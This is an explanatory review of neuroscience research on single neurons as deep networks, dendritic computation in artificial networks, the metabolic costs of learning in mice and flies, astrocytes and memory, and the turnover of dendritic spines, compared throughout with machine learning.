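*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* first tested its method on a simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. An artificial neural network with one hidden unit was enough to copy it. Copying the detailed model neuron took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. This larger network explained 94.6% of the variation in the detailed neuron's voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the original simulation. The final version of the paper (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers.

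Without NMDA receptors, the simulated cell had only AMPA receptors to carry excitation, and a single hidden layer of 128 units explained 95% of the variation. Synapses on the most distant dendrites then had almost no influence on the neuron's output. The cell still had its calcium channels, so NMDA receptors account for most of the extra depth.

Much of the complexity also comes from having many branches. A network with a single layer of four units was enough to model one nine-synapse branch of a mouse neuron. One unit responded most to inputs that arrived in order from the tip towards the cell body, so the network had learned the branch's stronger response to that order.

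### Human and rat neurons

Human neurons seem to be harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study that applied the fitting method to simulated neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human and rat cortex. Deeper networks copied neurons from both species more accurately, but the copies of human neurons remained less accurate than those of rat neurons.

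One likely reason is that human neurons have larger dendritic trees, with more room for branches to act independently. In the simulations, a human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron.

The larger trees also affect timing by drawing current away from the start of the axon, which makes the voltage there change faster and the spike begin more steeply. Human neurons can follow changes in their input at up to about 400 to 600 cycles a second, compared with only 100 to 200 for rat neurons.

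These differences could help human brains, but the comparisons don't test this. The modelled cells are also a small sample, because the human data come from tissue removed during surgery.

### Why a neuron can be hard to copy without being powerful

Beniaguev and colleagues gave their simulated neuron random inputs, so the experiment measured how complicated its responses were, not whether they were useful. Predicting exactly when each drop will fall from a leaking tap might also take a large network, even though the tap isn't solving a problem. The researchers suggest training the simulated neuron on a real task, such as recognising handwritten digits.

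The number of layers is also an upper bound, because the training might have missed a smaller network. And it depends on which features of the neuron the copy has to reproduce. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's output. That work predicted average firing rates, which are much easier to predict than the output at each millisecond.

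Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a hippocampal neuron with 2,200 inputs, timed as they might be when an animal runs round a circular track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage below the firing threshold, about as much as deep networks did. But both kinds of model missed small jumps in voltage caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites, and these jumps strongly affected when the cell fired. Adding layers didn't solve this problem. The predictions improved most when the model's units could respond briefly and then fall silent while the input continued.

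Kim and colleagues also criticise the score that Beniaguev and colleagues used to assess spike predictions, which also underlies the comparison of human and rat neurons. The score measures how reliably a network ranks moments with a spike above moments without one. Almost every millisecond has no spike, so a network can score well while making many mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires once a second, and a network correctly predicts 90% of the spikes but also predicts spikes in 1% of the silent milliseconds. It would predict about 11 spikes a second, of which about 10 would be false.

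Even if a seven-layer network matched a neuron's behavior perfectly, the neuron could not necessarily learn everything the network can. Training a deep network adjusts the weights in every layer. In the network that imitates a neuron, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, only the first layer corresponds to synapses that can change, while the later layers represent fixed properties of the cell. Being hard to imitate also doesn't make a device intelligent. A chip's multiplier is not intelligent, even though a group of neurons would have great difficulty reproducing its exact 16-bit multiplications.

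### Fewer weights or less wiring?

A more direct test is to give artificial networks dendrites and see whether they do better at useful tasks. Chavlis and Poirazi did this in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2025). Each branch in their dendritic networks sampled only part of the input, and the networks matched or beat standard ones while using fewer weights.

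In *Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors*, Islam, Niu and colleagues (2025) report a similar saving for a proposed hardware neuron. They built and measured a transistor with three input gates that act like dendritic branches, then used the measurements to simulate networks that classify small pictures of clothing. They randomly assigned each of a neuron's incoming weights to one of its branches. The best network without dendrites was 90.03% accurate, and a network with three branches per neuron matched that accuracy with about a seventeenth of the weights.

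Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has Poirazi as a co-author, came to a different conclusion. They replaced the point neurons in ResNet-18, a well-known image-recognition network, with dendritic neurons and trained the networks on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A dendritic neuron with K branches has more weights than a point neuron, so they used fewer neurons to keep the comparison fair. If a standard layer has D inputs and D neurons, it has D² weights. With D/√K inputs and neurons, and K branches per neuron, the dendritic layer has

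K × (D/√K)² = D²

weights too, and needs the same amount of computation. A layer of 1,024 point neurons, for example, becomes a layer of 256 neurons with 16 branches each.

On these equal terms, the dendrites gave the networks little or no extra learning capacity. But accuracy stayed about the same as long as the dendritic network had at least a quarter as many neurons. With a quarter as many, the layer in the example passes on 256 numbers instead of 1,024. Tests with speech recognition and transformers led to similar conclusions.

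Sparsity, the share of possible connections that a network leaves out, can reconcile the two sets of results. For an image of 784 pixels, a layer of 128 point neurons that each receive every pixel has 100,352 weights. A layer of 128 neurons with 8 nonlinear branches each, where each branch receives only 16 pixels, has 1,024 branches but only 16,384 weights, about a sixth as many. If the second layer recognises images just as well, its dendrites could be the reason, or most of the first layer's weights could have been redundant.

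Wu and colleagues separated these explanations by removing 85% of the weights from both kinds of network. Point neurons and dendritic neurons again performed about equally well, down to the same limit of a quarter as many neurons. They conclude that the savings in earlier studies probably came mainly from sparse connections and the small size of the branches, which reduces redundancy. They add that Chavlis and Poirazi did not specifically separate the effect of sparsity from that of dendrites.

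This explanation is convincing, and it means software can get much of the benefit by pruning ordinary networks. The savings in weights are still real. In a brain, dendrites may be part of why connections are sparse, since a branch has room for only a limited number of synapses.

### What fewer outputs save

Passing on fewer numbers matters because moving data usually takes more energy than arithmetic, though the amount saved depends on the hardware. The layer of 10,000 units from the earlier examples has 100 million weights, and for each input it receives 10,000 numbers and sends out 10,000. With 16 branches per neuron, the layer receives 2,500 numbers and sends out 2,500, but still has 100 million weights.

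Suppose a chip fetches every weight once per batch and moves every input and output once. For a single input, weights make up nearly all the traffic, so dendrites reduce the traffic by only 0.015%. For a batch of 10,000, dendrites cut it from 300 million numbers to 150 million. On ordinary chips, dendrites would therefore help a busy data centre much more than a robot that handles one input at a time.

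Dendrites could also reduce the memory needed for training, because backpropagation has to keep intermediate results until the error comes back through the layers. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a small layer of point neurons stores 128 bits. The dendritic version would need 320 bits if it stored every branch's output in full. But with a common choice of activation function, backpropagation only requires a record of whether each branch was on or off, which takes one bit per branch and reduces the total to 80 bits.

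A brain doesn't move its weights, and it uses far more energy on long-distance signalling than on combining inputs. Having a quarter as many neurons saves less than three-quarters of the wiring, though, because each axon has to reach four times as many synapses. If the synapses are scattered at random over a flat surface, the length of the shortest branching wire that links n of them grows roughly as √n. Each neuron's wire is twice as long, but there are a quarter as many wires, so the total length halves. In three dimensions, each wire's length grows roughly as n^(2/3), and the total falls by about 37%.

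Sharing one output among many branches also loses information, because when a neuron outputs 1, the output doesn't show which of its branches was responsible. This loss probably limits how many neurons can be replaced with branches in these networks. Wu and colleagues' networks passed on ordinary numbers rather than spikes, so the exact limit may differ in a brain.

Machine learning already has related methods. Image-recognition networks have long used pooling, which combines several outputs into one, for example by taking their average or maximum. Maxout networks similarly take the largest of several weighted sums.

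### When branches improve accuracy

More recent tests suggest that dendrites help most when neurons or connections are scarce. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dendrites to neurons without them, keeping the number of synapses equal. Dendrites made small groups of neurons more accurate at sorting small photographs into ten categories. The advantage shrank as the groups grew, and with 64 neurons it was small or absent.

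The researchers then rearranged each neuron's 120 dendritic compartments without changing the number of synapses or weights. In one arrangement, all 120 connected directly to the cell body. In another, the dendrites split into three at each of four levels (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120). The deeper trees were no better at recognising clean images, which is some evidence against the idea that a neuron's resemblance to a deep network is useful in itself. Accuracy did improve when each branch received pixels from one small region of the image, which is another benefit of well-chosen sparse connections.

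Noise changed the result. Safaai and colleagues compared two ways for inhibition (I) to counter excitation (E). In a branch that receives no signals from other branches, these are

E − I and E/(1 + E + I).

The second, called shunting, resembles an inhibitory synapse opening channels that let current leak away. No design was best under all conditions. Deep trees with shunting stayed more accurate when the researchers added noise to the pixels, but subtraction worked better when the overall scale of the image changed strongly.

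Safaai and colleagues also replaced dense layers in a larger network with sparse dendritic ones and got similar accuracy with fewer connections. However, learning which connections to keep can require a much larger set of candidate weights, so the reduction may apply only after training.

In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) chose a task that suits dendrites particularly well. Each example consisted of 200 numbers and belonged to one of four classes. The class depended only on which numbers tended to rise and fall together, so no single number gave any information about it. A single layer of point neurons can't solve this task. Four dendritic neurons could learn to solve it, and turning off the nonlinear responses of their branches made them less accurate. Related inputs also tended to gather on the same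 branch during training, as they do in real neurons. But a standard statistical method that compares pairs of inputs can solve the task too, so the result doesn't show that dendrites have an ability that software lacks.

### Separate signals for learning

Dendrites may matter more for how a brain learns than for what it can compute. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that a brain needs dendrites even if a neuron is equivalent to a deep network of point neurons, which could suggest that dendrites are unnecessary. Their reason is that a brain can't easily run backpropagation, which has to carry precise errors back to distant synapses and match them with earlier activity.

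A neuron with separate compartments can hold two signals at once. In one model, ordinary inputs arrive at the dendrite, while a teaching signal arrives at the cell body and pushes its firing towards the desired rate. Each synapse on the dendrite then changes by

Δw = η(s − p)r,

where s is the cell body's actual firing rate, p is the rate that the dendrite's voltage alone would produce, r is the rate of the incoming spikes and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the teaching signal raises the rate to 12 spikes a second when the dendrite alone would produce 8. With r = 5 and η = 0.001, the weight rises by 0.001 × 4 × 5 = 0.02. Changes stop once the dendrite produces the right rate without help. Everything the synapse needs is available inside its own neuron.

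This explains how a neuron could correct its own errors, but the network still has to deliver a suitable teaching signal to each neuron. Von Hünerbein and colleagues review several circuits that could do this. Some evidence supports the separation of signals that the models require. In freely moving animals, for example, spikes occur several times more often in dendrites than in the cell body. That doesn't show that the difference between the two guides learning as it does in the models.

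Software has less need for a local learning rule, because a computer can store intermediate results and send errors wherever they are needed. Hu and colleagues note that backpropagation remains highly effective on conventional hardware with plenty of shared memory. Local learning would be more useful on chips that keep memory and processing together, where sending errors back through the whole network would use much of the energy the design is meant to save.

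## How energy supply regulates neurons and learning

The model neurons described so far always have enough energy to fire and learn. Living neurons need a steady supply of fuel, and when it runs short they can become less precise or stop forming some kinds of memory. Chips avoid this problem, but an energy limit can also lead a network to better ways of handling information, and software can imitate the limit.

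### From blood sugar to ATP

Glucose passes from the blood into neurons and astrocytes. The cells split each molecule into two molecules of pyruvate, which yields a little ATP. Mitochondria, compartments inside the cell, then use oxygen to break down the pyruvate and make most of the ATP. Astrocytes touch both blood vessels and synapses, so they are well placed to pass fuel to neurons. They turn some glucose into lactate, which neurons can convert into pyruvate. Biologists disagree about how much of a neuron's fuel arrives this way. When glucose is scarce, other fuels can replace it. In starving fruit flies, non-neuronal cells called glia make ketone bodies for neurons to burn, as Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022) found in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*.

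Cells also monitor their own energy. An enzyme called AMPK becomes active when energy runs low and slows processes that use a lot of it, such as making proteins. Some neurons have potassium channels that open when ATP falls, which makes the cell harder to excite. If ATP runs out, the membrane pumps stop and neurons lose the voltage across their membranes within minutes.

The brain needs energy to keep a memory even when the memory isn't being used, whereas a flash chip keeps its bits without power. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* divides the energy used per synapse by the information a synapse can hold, and gets about 30,000 to 60,000 ATP molecules per second for each bit. Storage alone takes less, because this figure includes signalling and everything else the tissue does.

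### What underfed mice lose

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted male mice's food until the mice weighed 15% less than normal. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that any effect would come from the long shortage rather than immediate hunger.

The excitatory currents flowing into neurons in the visual cortex fell by 29%, as did the calculated amount of ATP needed to reverse them. These currents account for about 57% of the energy that grey matter uses for electrical signalling, so the change saves about 17% of that energy. Recordings from brain slices showed that the currents fell because each open AMPA receptor let through 37% less current. Measurements with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex of living mice was using less energy.

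The neurons still fired as often as before, because two other changes compensated. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so each unit of current moved the voltage further. Voltage equals current times resistance, and

0.71 × 1.22 ≈ 0.87,

so inputs should have moved the voltage about 87% as far as in well-fed mice. The measured figure was 83%. The resting voltage also rose by 6 to 7 millivolts, which brought the neurons closer to their firing threshold and made up the difference.

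However, both changes made the neurons more sensitive to noise, which probably comes from ion channels that open and close at random. Many neurons in this area respond best to lines at a particular angle, and weak responses to other angles now triggered spikes more often, so the range of angles that made a neuron fire widened by 32%. A computer program could still use the neurons' activity to tell a film of a park from a film of a mouse cage, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place. The mice had similar trouble when they had to swim towards one of two striped patterns. They did as well as well-fed mice when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5 degrees.

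Levels of leptin, a hormone released by fat cells, fell in the underfed mice. Ten days of extra leptin returned their visual precision to normal, even though their food was still restricted. The cortex therefore seems to adjust its precision to a signal about the body's reserves, and the loss of precision wasn't simply a result of neurons running out of fuel.

Female mice responded less. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, compared the sexes after the same percentage weight loss:

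| Change in underfed mice | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% |
| ATP use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% |
| Selectivity for the angle of lines | −27% | −13% |

None of the changes in females was statistically significant. But they all went in the same direction as in males, and the cortical measurements involved only 7 to 12 females per group, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

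Computers can also save energy by computing less precisely. A robot's software could switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights when the battery runs low, much as the male mice's cortex responds to leptin.

### Why learning takes energy

To strengthen a synapse for the long term, a cell has to make proteins, move them to the right place and build them in. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* cites an estimate from rat brains that plasticity uses 4 to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission. Although this share is fairly small, experiments on fruit flies suggest that the energy used for plasticity can affect whether an animal survives.

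Researchers teach flies to avoid an odour by pairing it with electric shocks. Spaced training, in which the flies rest between sessions, forms a memory that lasts up to a week and requires the flies to make new proteins. Massed training, in which the sessions run without rest, forms a memory that fades within a day or two and requires no new proteins.

Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, trained flies that had eaten nothing for 21 hours, pairing an odour with shocks in spaced sessions. The flies formed only a shorter-lived memory. Two pairs of dopamine neurons, whose slow rhythm normally starts the formation of a lasting memory, stayed much quieter than in fed flies. When the researchers forced these neurons to fire, the starving flies did form lasting memories, but they died about 30% sooner. Activating the neurons didn't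 shorten the flies' lives if they had no training, or if the odour and shocks came separately and they learned nothing. So forming the memory probably caused the earlier deaths.

Hungry flies can still form a lasting memory of an odour paired with sugar after only one session. Plaçais and Preat suggest that the flies can spare the energy for this memory because they have just found food.

Increased energy use also helps to start the formation of lasting memories. In *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body is the trigger*, Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) found that mitochondria in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, burn more pyruvate after spaced training. When they removed a brake on this process, flies formed a lasting memory after two spaced sessions instead of the usual five.

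Plaçais and colleagues also found that normal flies ate twice as much sugar after spaced training as flies that had received the odour and the shocks separately. Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*. In a well-fed fly, other neurons normally silence the brain's sugar sensors. Spaced training lifts this inhibition for a while, so the fly eats as if it were hungry. The sugar then activates the sensors, which trigger the release of a hormone that makes the memory last. At least some of the extra eating is therefore part of the signal to store the memory, so the doubled intake doesn't measure how much energy the memory takes.

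The shorter-lived memory also requires energy. *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila* (Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons in the mushroom body use more ATP after massed training and make it by burning fat supplied by glia.

### Holding changes in a temporary form

Learning can waste energy by changing a synapse and then changing it back. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, modelled this by assuming that the energy needed to change a synapse's weight is proportional to the size of the change, in either direction. Raising a weight by 1 after one example and lowering it by 1 after the next therefore uses 2 units of energy and leaves the weight where it began.

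They trained a point neuron with N inputs to sort P random patterns into two groups. Its weights wandered almost at random until they reached a combination that worked. Compared with moving every weight straight to its final value, this used more energy by a factor of about

√(πP) / (2 − P/N).

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patterns, the factor is 56. With 1,900 patterns, close to the neuron's maximum of 2,000, the formula gives about 770. Li and van Rossum put the figure at about 900, because the weights in their simulations ended up slightly closer to their starting values than they would in a purely random walk.

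Synaptic caching saves energy by dividing each weight into a temporary part and a permanent part. Learning changes the temporary part, which fades with time. When the temporary part passes a threshold, the synapse adds it to the permanent part and resets the temporary part to zero. Suppose each update moves a weight one unit up or down at random, and the threshold is 10 units. A random walk takes about 10² = 100 updates to reach the threshold. The synapse then makes one permanent change of 10 units instead of 100 changes of 1 unit, which uses a tenth of the energy. A higher threshold saves more energy on permanent changes, but large temporary changes may take energy to maintain and can fade before they become permanent, so an intermediate threshold works best.

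Caching could also save energy in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training used at least 20 times the minimum energy. With caching, energy use ranged from close to the minimum to no lower than in ordinary training, depending on how fast temporary changes faded and how much energy they took to maintain. A network of spiking neurons saved 80%, but only on the assumption that temporary changes never fade and take no energy to maintain. Nobody has measured these quantities at a synapse, and Pavlowsky and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the most generous assumptions.

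*Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* likens caching to batching in machine learning, where a training program adds up the adjustments from many examples before it changes the weights. On an ordinary chip, writing a new value takes about the same energy whether the change is large or small, so batching already saves energy by reducing the number of writes.

### How an energy limit shapes a network

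A shortage of energy can also change what a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell describe two neurons that have to represent two unrelated quantities, each varying between −1 and 1. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so each needs a baseline high enough to keep its response from falling below zero. If each neuron represents one quantity, a baseline of 1 is enough. If each represents an equal mixture of the two, (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, the lowest value is −√2, so the baseline has to be √2, or about 1.41. Both arrangements carry the same information, but the mixed one needs 41% more firing on average. A limit on energy therefore favours neurons that specialise, as many neurons in the brain do.

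Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether an energy limit could also teach a network to predict. In the theory of predictive coding, the brain cancels the input it expects and passes on mainly what is surprising. Researchers usually build this arrangement into their models by hand. Ali and colleagues instead used 784 units with no special structure, each of which received the brightness of one pixel along with signals from the other units. The network watched handwritten digits appear in numerical order, with 0 following 9. Training adjusted the connections W between the units to minimise

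Σ|xₜ + Waₜ₋₁|,

where xₜ is the current image and aₜ₋₁ is the units' previous activity. This sum stands in for the energy used by spikes and synapses.

The network couldn't switch off the images, so it could save energy only by cancelling them with inhibition, which required predicting the next digit. It learned to do this, and its predictions became sharper as each sequence went on. About 17 units specialised in prediction, while others responded to errors. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network could no longer identify its position in the sequence and produced a single blurred average of all the digits.

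The result is less surprising than it sounds because, if −Waₜ₋₁ is the network's guess at the next image, the sum above is exactly the error of that guess, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Their networks also had no other task. Still, the experiment shows that prediction doesn't need a built-in hierarchy. It also shows that the choice of energy measure matters, because networks trained only to keep their output low sent out strong, imprecise inhibition, which reduced firing but used more energy at the synapses than it saved.

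Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, tested limits on connections in networks that used a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. They allowed only positive weights and made connections compete, so that few stayed strong. The networks classified video clips from sound and images that an earlier system had processed.

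The researchers then estimated how much information about the input each network kept for a given amount of useful information about the category. In the main comparisons, the Hebbian networks kept less unnecessary information than equally sparse networks trained with backpropagation. They weren't more accurate overall, and on some datasets they did slightly worse. Shallow networks trained with backpropagation came close to the Hebbian result when they too could use only positive weights, so this constraint may matter as much as the learning rule. Inoue and colleagues didn't measure energy, but treat their information measure as a stand-in for it.

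### The same pressure in software

A programmer can create this kind of pressure with a penalty term. Instead of minimising only the error, training minimises

error + λΣ|a| + μΣ|w|,

where a stands for the activity of each unit, w for each weight, and λ and μ for how heavily the programmer penalises them. Suppose two networks both have an error of 0.10, but their total activity is 500 and 50. With λ = 0.001 and μ = 0, their scores are 0.60 and 0.15, so training favours the quieter network. It does so even if the computer has unlimited power, because the training program only follows the score. Machine learning calls such penalties regularisation and has used them for decades.

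A programmer can also strengthen, weaken or remove the penalty, whereas an animal can't remove the limits its metabolism imposes. In software, the penalty affects learning but doesn't by itself reduce the energy an ordinary chip uses. Saving energy also requires pruning or special hardware.

### Do astrocytes compute?

Astrocytes may regulate neurons as well as deliver fuel to them. Each astrocyte touches many synapses, and its calcium level rises and falls with nearby activity. These calcium signals usually last seconds, far longer than a spike. Astrocytes can also release substances that change how neurons respond. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) reports evidence that astrocytes help regulate mental and emotional states, a role that a wiring diagram of neurons alone would not show.

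The strongest evidence that astrocytes play a role in memory comes from experiments that manipulate particular ones. The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* describes work by Williamson, Kwon and colleagues, who found that learning switches on the gene Fos in about 2 to 4% of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus. When the researchers later activated those cells artificially, the mice recalled the memory in a place unconnected with it. Deleting the gene from astrocytes disrupted both learning and recall. In another brain area, reactivating selected astrocytes made animals seek a reward without a cue.

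Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) found in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* that emotional experiences mark small groups of astrocytes for days, and that recall can reactivate them. Hunterton (2026), in *Your brain's support cells keep their own time*, describes a study in which waves of calcium passed through astrocytes in a particular order as mice formed a fear memory. The same waves recurred when the mice returned to the place where they had formed the memory, but not when they entered a new one.

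These experiments measured calcium, gene activity and behaviour, and they show that astrocytes influence memory but not that they store it. The astrocytes in Williamson and colleagues' experiments lay close to neurons involved in the same memory, so activating the astrocytes could have triggered recall by making those neurons easier to excite. The effect also depends on which cells researchers stimulate and how. *The Role of Astrocytes in Synaptic Dysfunction and Memory Deficits in Alzheimer's Disease* cites experiments in which raising calcium in astrocytes of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, impaired fear memory.

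Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) propose in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* that astrocytes themselves store memories. In their mathematical model, an astrocyte has a fine branch at each synapse, and calcium flows between the branches. The model stores memories in the numbers that set how strongly each branch affects the others. When the network receives part of a memory, the neurons, synapses and astrocyte interact until the network settles into the complete memory.

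The model is appealing because the number of memories it can hold grows faster than the size of the network. A fully connected network of 100 neurons, for example, has about 10,000 synapses. If every branch could influence every other, there would be about 100 million connections between branches, each with its own adjustable strength. But the adjustable calcium pathways are an assumption, and none of the experiments above measured them. A real astrocyte would also have to keep a vast number of pathways separate within one cell.

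Even if the model is right, silicon computers can already perform the operation it describes. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that their networks are closely related to modern Hopfield networks, a type of software memory that works much like attention in a transformer. Astrocytes could still be a compact way to build such a memory out of cells.

### A burden or a way to set priorities?

A sceptic could argue that nearly all this regulation is a burden of being alive. A data centre doesn't have to forget something when energy is short, and the underfed mice lost visual precision without gaining any visual ability in return. Chips do face limits on power and money, but their owners deal with these by buying electricity or choosing a smaller model, without the circuits needing leptin or glia.

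One argument is that limited energy forces a brain to spend it on what matters most. A fly doesn't make every experience a permanent memory, and its energy sensors influence which ones it keeps. ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* suggests that such circuits may help determine what is worth remembering. Chiel and colleagues contrast this with artificial networks, which treat every training example as equally important, so a fact's influence depends on how often it appears. They expect that choosing training data by its value to the learner would save energy.

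The reply is right that allocation matters, but that doesn't make hunger a good way to do it. A starving fly fails to store a lasting memory of a danger because it has too little energy to spare, even though the danger may be just as real. A training program could rank examples by how much they improve the model and use more computation on the best ones, even when energy is plentiful. The difficult part is judging what will be useful, and neither an ATP sensor nor a penalty term is enough for that.

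## Growth and removal of connections

Levy and Calvert estimate that building synapses takes about a quarter of the cortex's power. Yet an adult brain keeps removing synapses and growing new ones, which may let it store more in a limited number of connections. Programs can rewire artificial networks too, but this brings little benefit on standard chips.

### How a spine forms and disappears

Many spines start as filopodia, thin protrusions without a head that can appear and vanish within 10 minutes. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* (Runge, Cardoso and de Chevigny, 2020) describes them as probes that search the surroundings for an axon. In young mice, about 15% of filopodia quickly become spine-like, and a fifth of those survive long term, so about 3 in 100 filopodia become lasting spines. Other spines grow directly from the dendrite when an axon releases glutamate nearby.

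When an axon and a dendrite touch, adhesion molecules on the two membranes bind to each other. Inside the cells, these molecules gather the parts of a working synapse, including vesicles in the axon and receptors in the dendrite. Large dendritic spines, which usually belong to strong synapses, tend to last much longer than small ones. When a synapse weakens, its spine shrinks and becomes more likely to disappear. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, also help remove synapses that carry certain chemical markers.

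Activity affects this process in two opposite ways, according to *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, an October 2026 review by Fauth, Lu and colleagues. A short burst of activity that strengthens synapses can also produce new spines within minutes, so neurons that fire together become better connected. Over longer periods, the effect often reverses. Neurons grow extra spines if researchers silence them for more than eight hours, and they lose spines during epileptic seizures. These changes help return activity to its usual level, although in some experiments prolonged silencing made neurons lose spines instead.

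Nobody can yet predict exactly where or when a spine will form or vanish. Larger and older spines are more stable, as are those with certain internal structures. But synapses form and disappear even when researchers block neural activity. Fauth and colleagues think this partly reflects causes that biologists haven't identified and partly real randomness.

### How long spines last

Researchers measure turnover by repeatedly photographing the same dendrite through a mouse's skull. The first two teams to do this in adult mice, in 2002, got very different results, shown in the first two rows of this table.

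| Area of the mouse brain | Age | Access | Spines that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker area of the cortex | 6–10 weeks | Glass window | 60% after 8 days |
| Visual cortex | 4 months | Thinned skull | 96% after 30 days |
| Whisker, motor and frontal cortex | 4–6 months | Thinned skull | 74% after 18 months |
| Hippocampus | 4–12 months | Glass window | 61% after 4 days |

The mice in the first row were younger, but Runge and colleagues attribute most of the difference to surgery. Replacing a piece of skull with glass can inflame the brain for up to 20 days and speed up spine turnover, and imaging of the mice in the first row began only a week after surgery. Later studies support the view that most spines in the adult cortex last for many months.

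Dendritic spines may turn over faster in the hippocampus. Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, used a microscope that can separate spines too close together for an ordinary one to tell apart. About 40% of the spines disappeared within four days, most of them small, while new ones kept the total steady. An ordinary microscope showed a loss of about 25% on the same dendrites. The researchers had to remove the cortex above the hippocampus to see it, so the surgery may have increased turnover here too.

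All of these figures come from mice. Spines also form and vanish within a week in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, as *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* reports.

### New spines during motor training

When a mouse learns to reach through a narrow gap for food, new spines appear in its motor cortex within an hour of the first session. About half of them last at least eight days, a larger share than usual for new spines, and mice that keep more of them perform better. According to *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*, spine formation rises for up to four days while the mouse acquires the skill. Elimination then rises from about day 5 to day 16 and returns the number of spines to normal.

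Learning speeds up the formation of spines, but few of the new ones are permanent. Mice older than four months formed about 8% new spines over two days when they learned to balance on a rotating rod, compared with 3% without training. Runge and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.04% of all spines are formed through learning and then last for life. That is about 4 of a neuron's 10,000 spines, but it could add up to 2 million across the mouse's cortex.

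Training doesn't always have this effect. *Excessive Formation and Stabilization of Dendritic Spine Clusters in the MECP2-Duplication Syndrome* reports that four sessions a day on the rod for four days produced no measurable increase in spine formation. The earlier study used 20 sessions a day for two days. The imaging may therefore detect the effects of intensive practice better than those of ordinary learning.

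### Erasing a skill with light

These experiments show that spines change while animals learn, but the changes could be a side effect. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*. They designed a protein that collects in recently formed or enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light.

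After mice with this protein learned to stay on the rotating rod, the researchers shone blue light on their motor cortex. The mice lost much of what they had learned, and those that had improved the most lost the most. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes two controls. Light had no effect on mice without the protein. Using light to shrink spines that a different movement task had enlarged in the same area also left the rotating-rod skill intact.

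Light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later, according to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. By then, the protein may have mostly marked spines that had grown spontaneously.

This is strong evidence that a skill depends on particular synapses. It's weaker evidence about rewiring, because the protein marked enlarged old spines as well as new ones, and the light shrank spines without necessarily removing them. Changes in the strength of existing synapses could explain much of the result.

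### Which spines survive fear learning

Learning can also involve losing connections. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, taught mice to associate a tone with an electric shock. They followed individual spines in the frontal cortex over several days and recorded each spine's calcium signals and shape. Of 454 spines they imaged just after training, 105 had disappeared two days later.

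Spines that responded strongly to the tone were more likely to survive. A spine was also more likely to disappear if other spines within 5 micrometres responded strongly, which suggests that neighbours compete. The second result is less certain because it didn't appear in a simple comparison, but came from a statistical method that uses each spine's response before training to estimate the effect of its response afterwards. The method works only if the earlier response has no other influence on survival, but a large spine might respond more and last longer regardless of what the mouse learned.

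The researchers then played the tone repeatedly without a shock until the mice stopped fearing it. New spines tended to grow near where others had disappeared during fear learning. But the regrown spines responded less to the tone than spines had before fear learning, so the mice had not simply restored the old circuit. The weaker response was measured in only 22 spines from a few animals.

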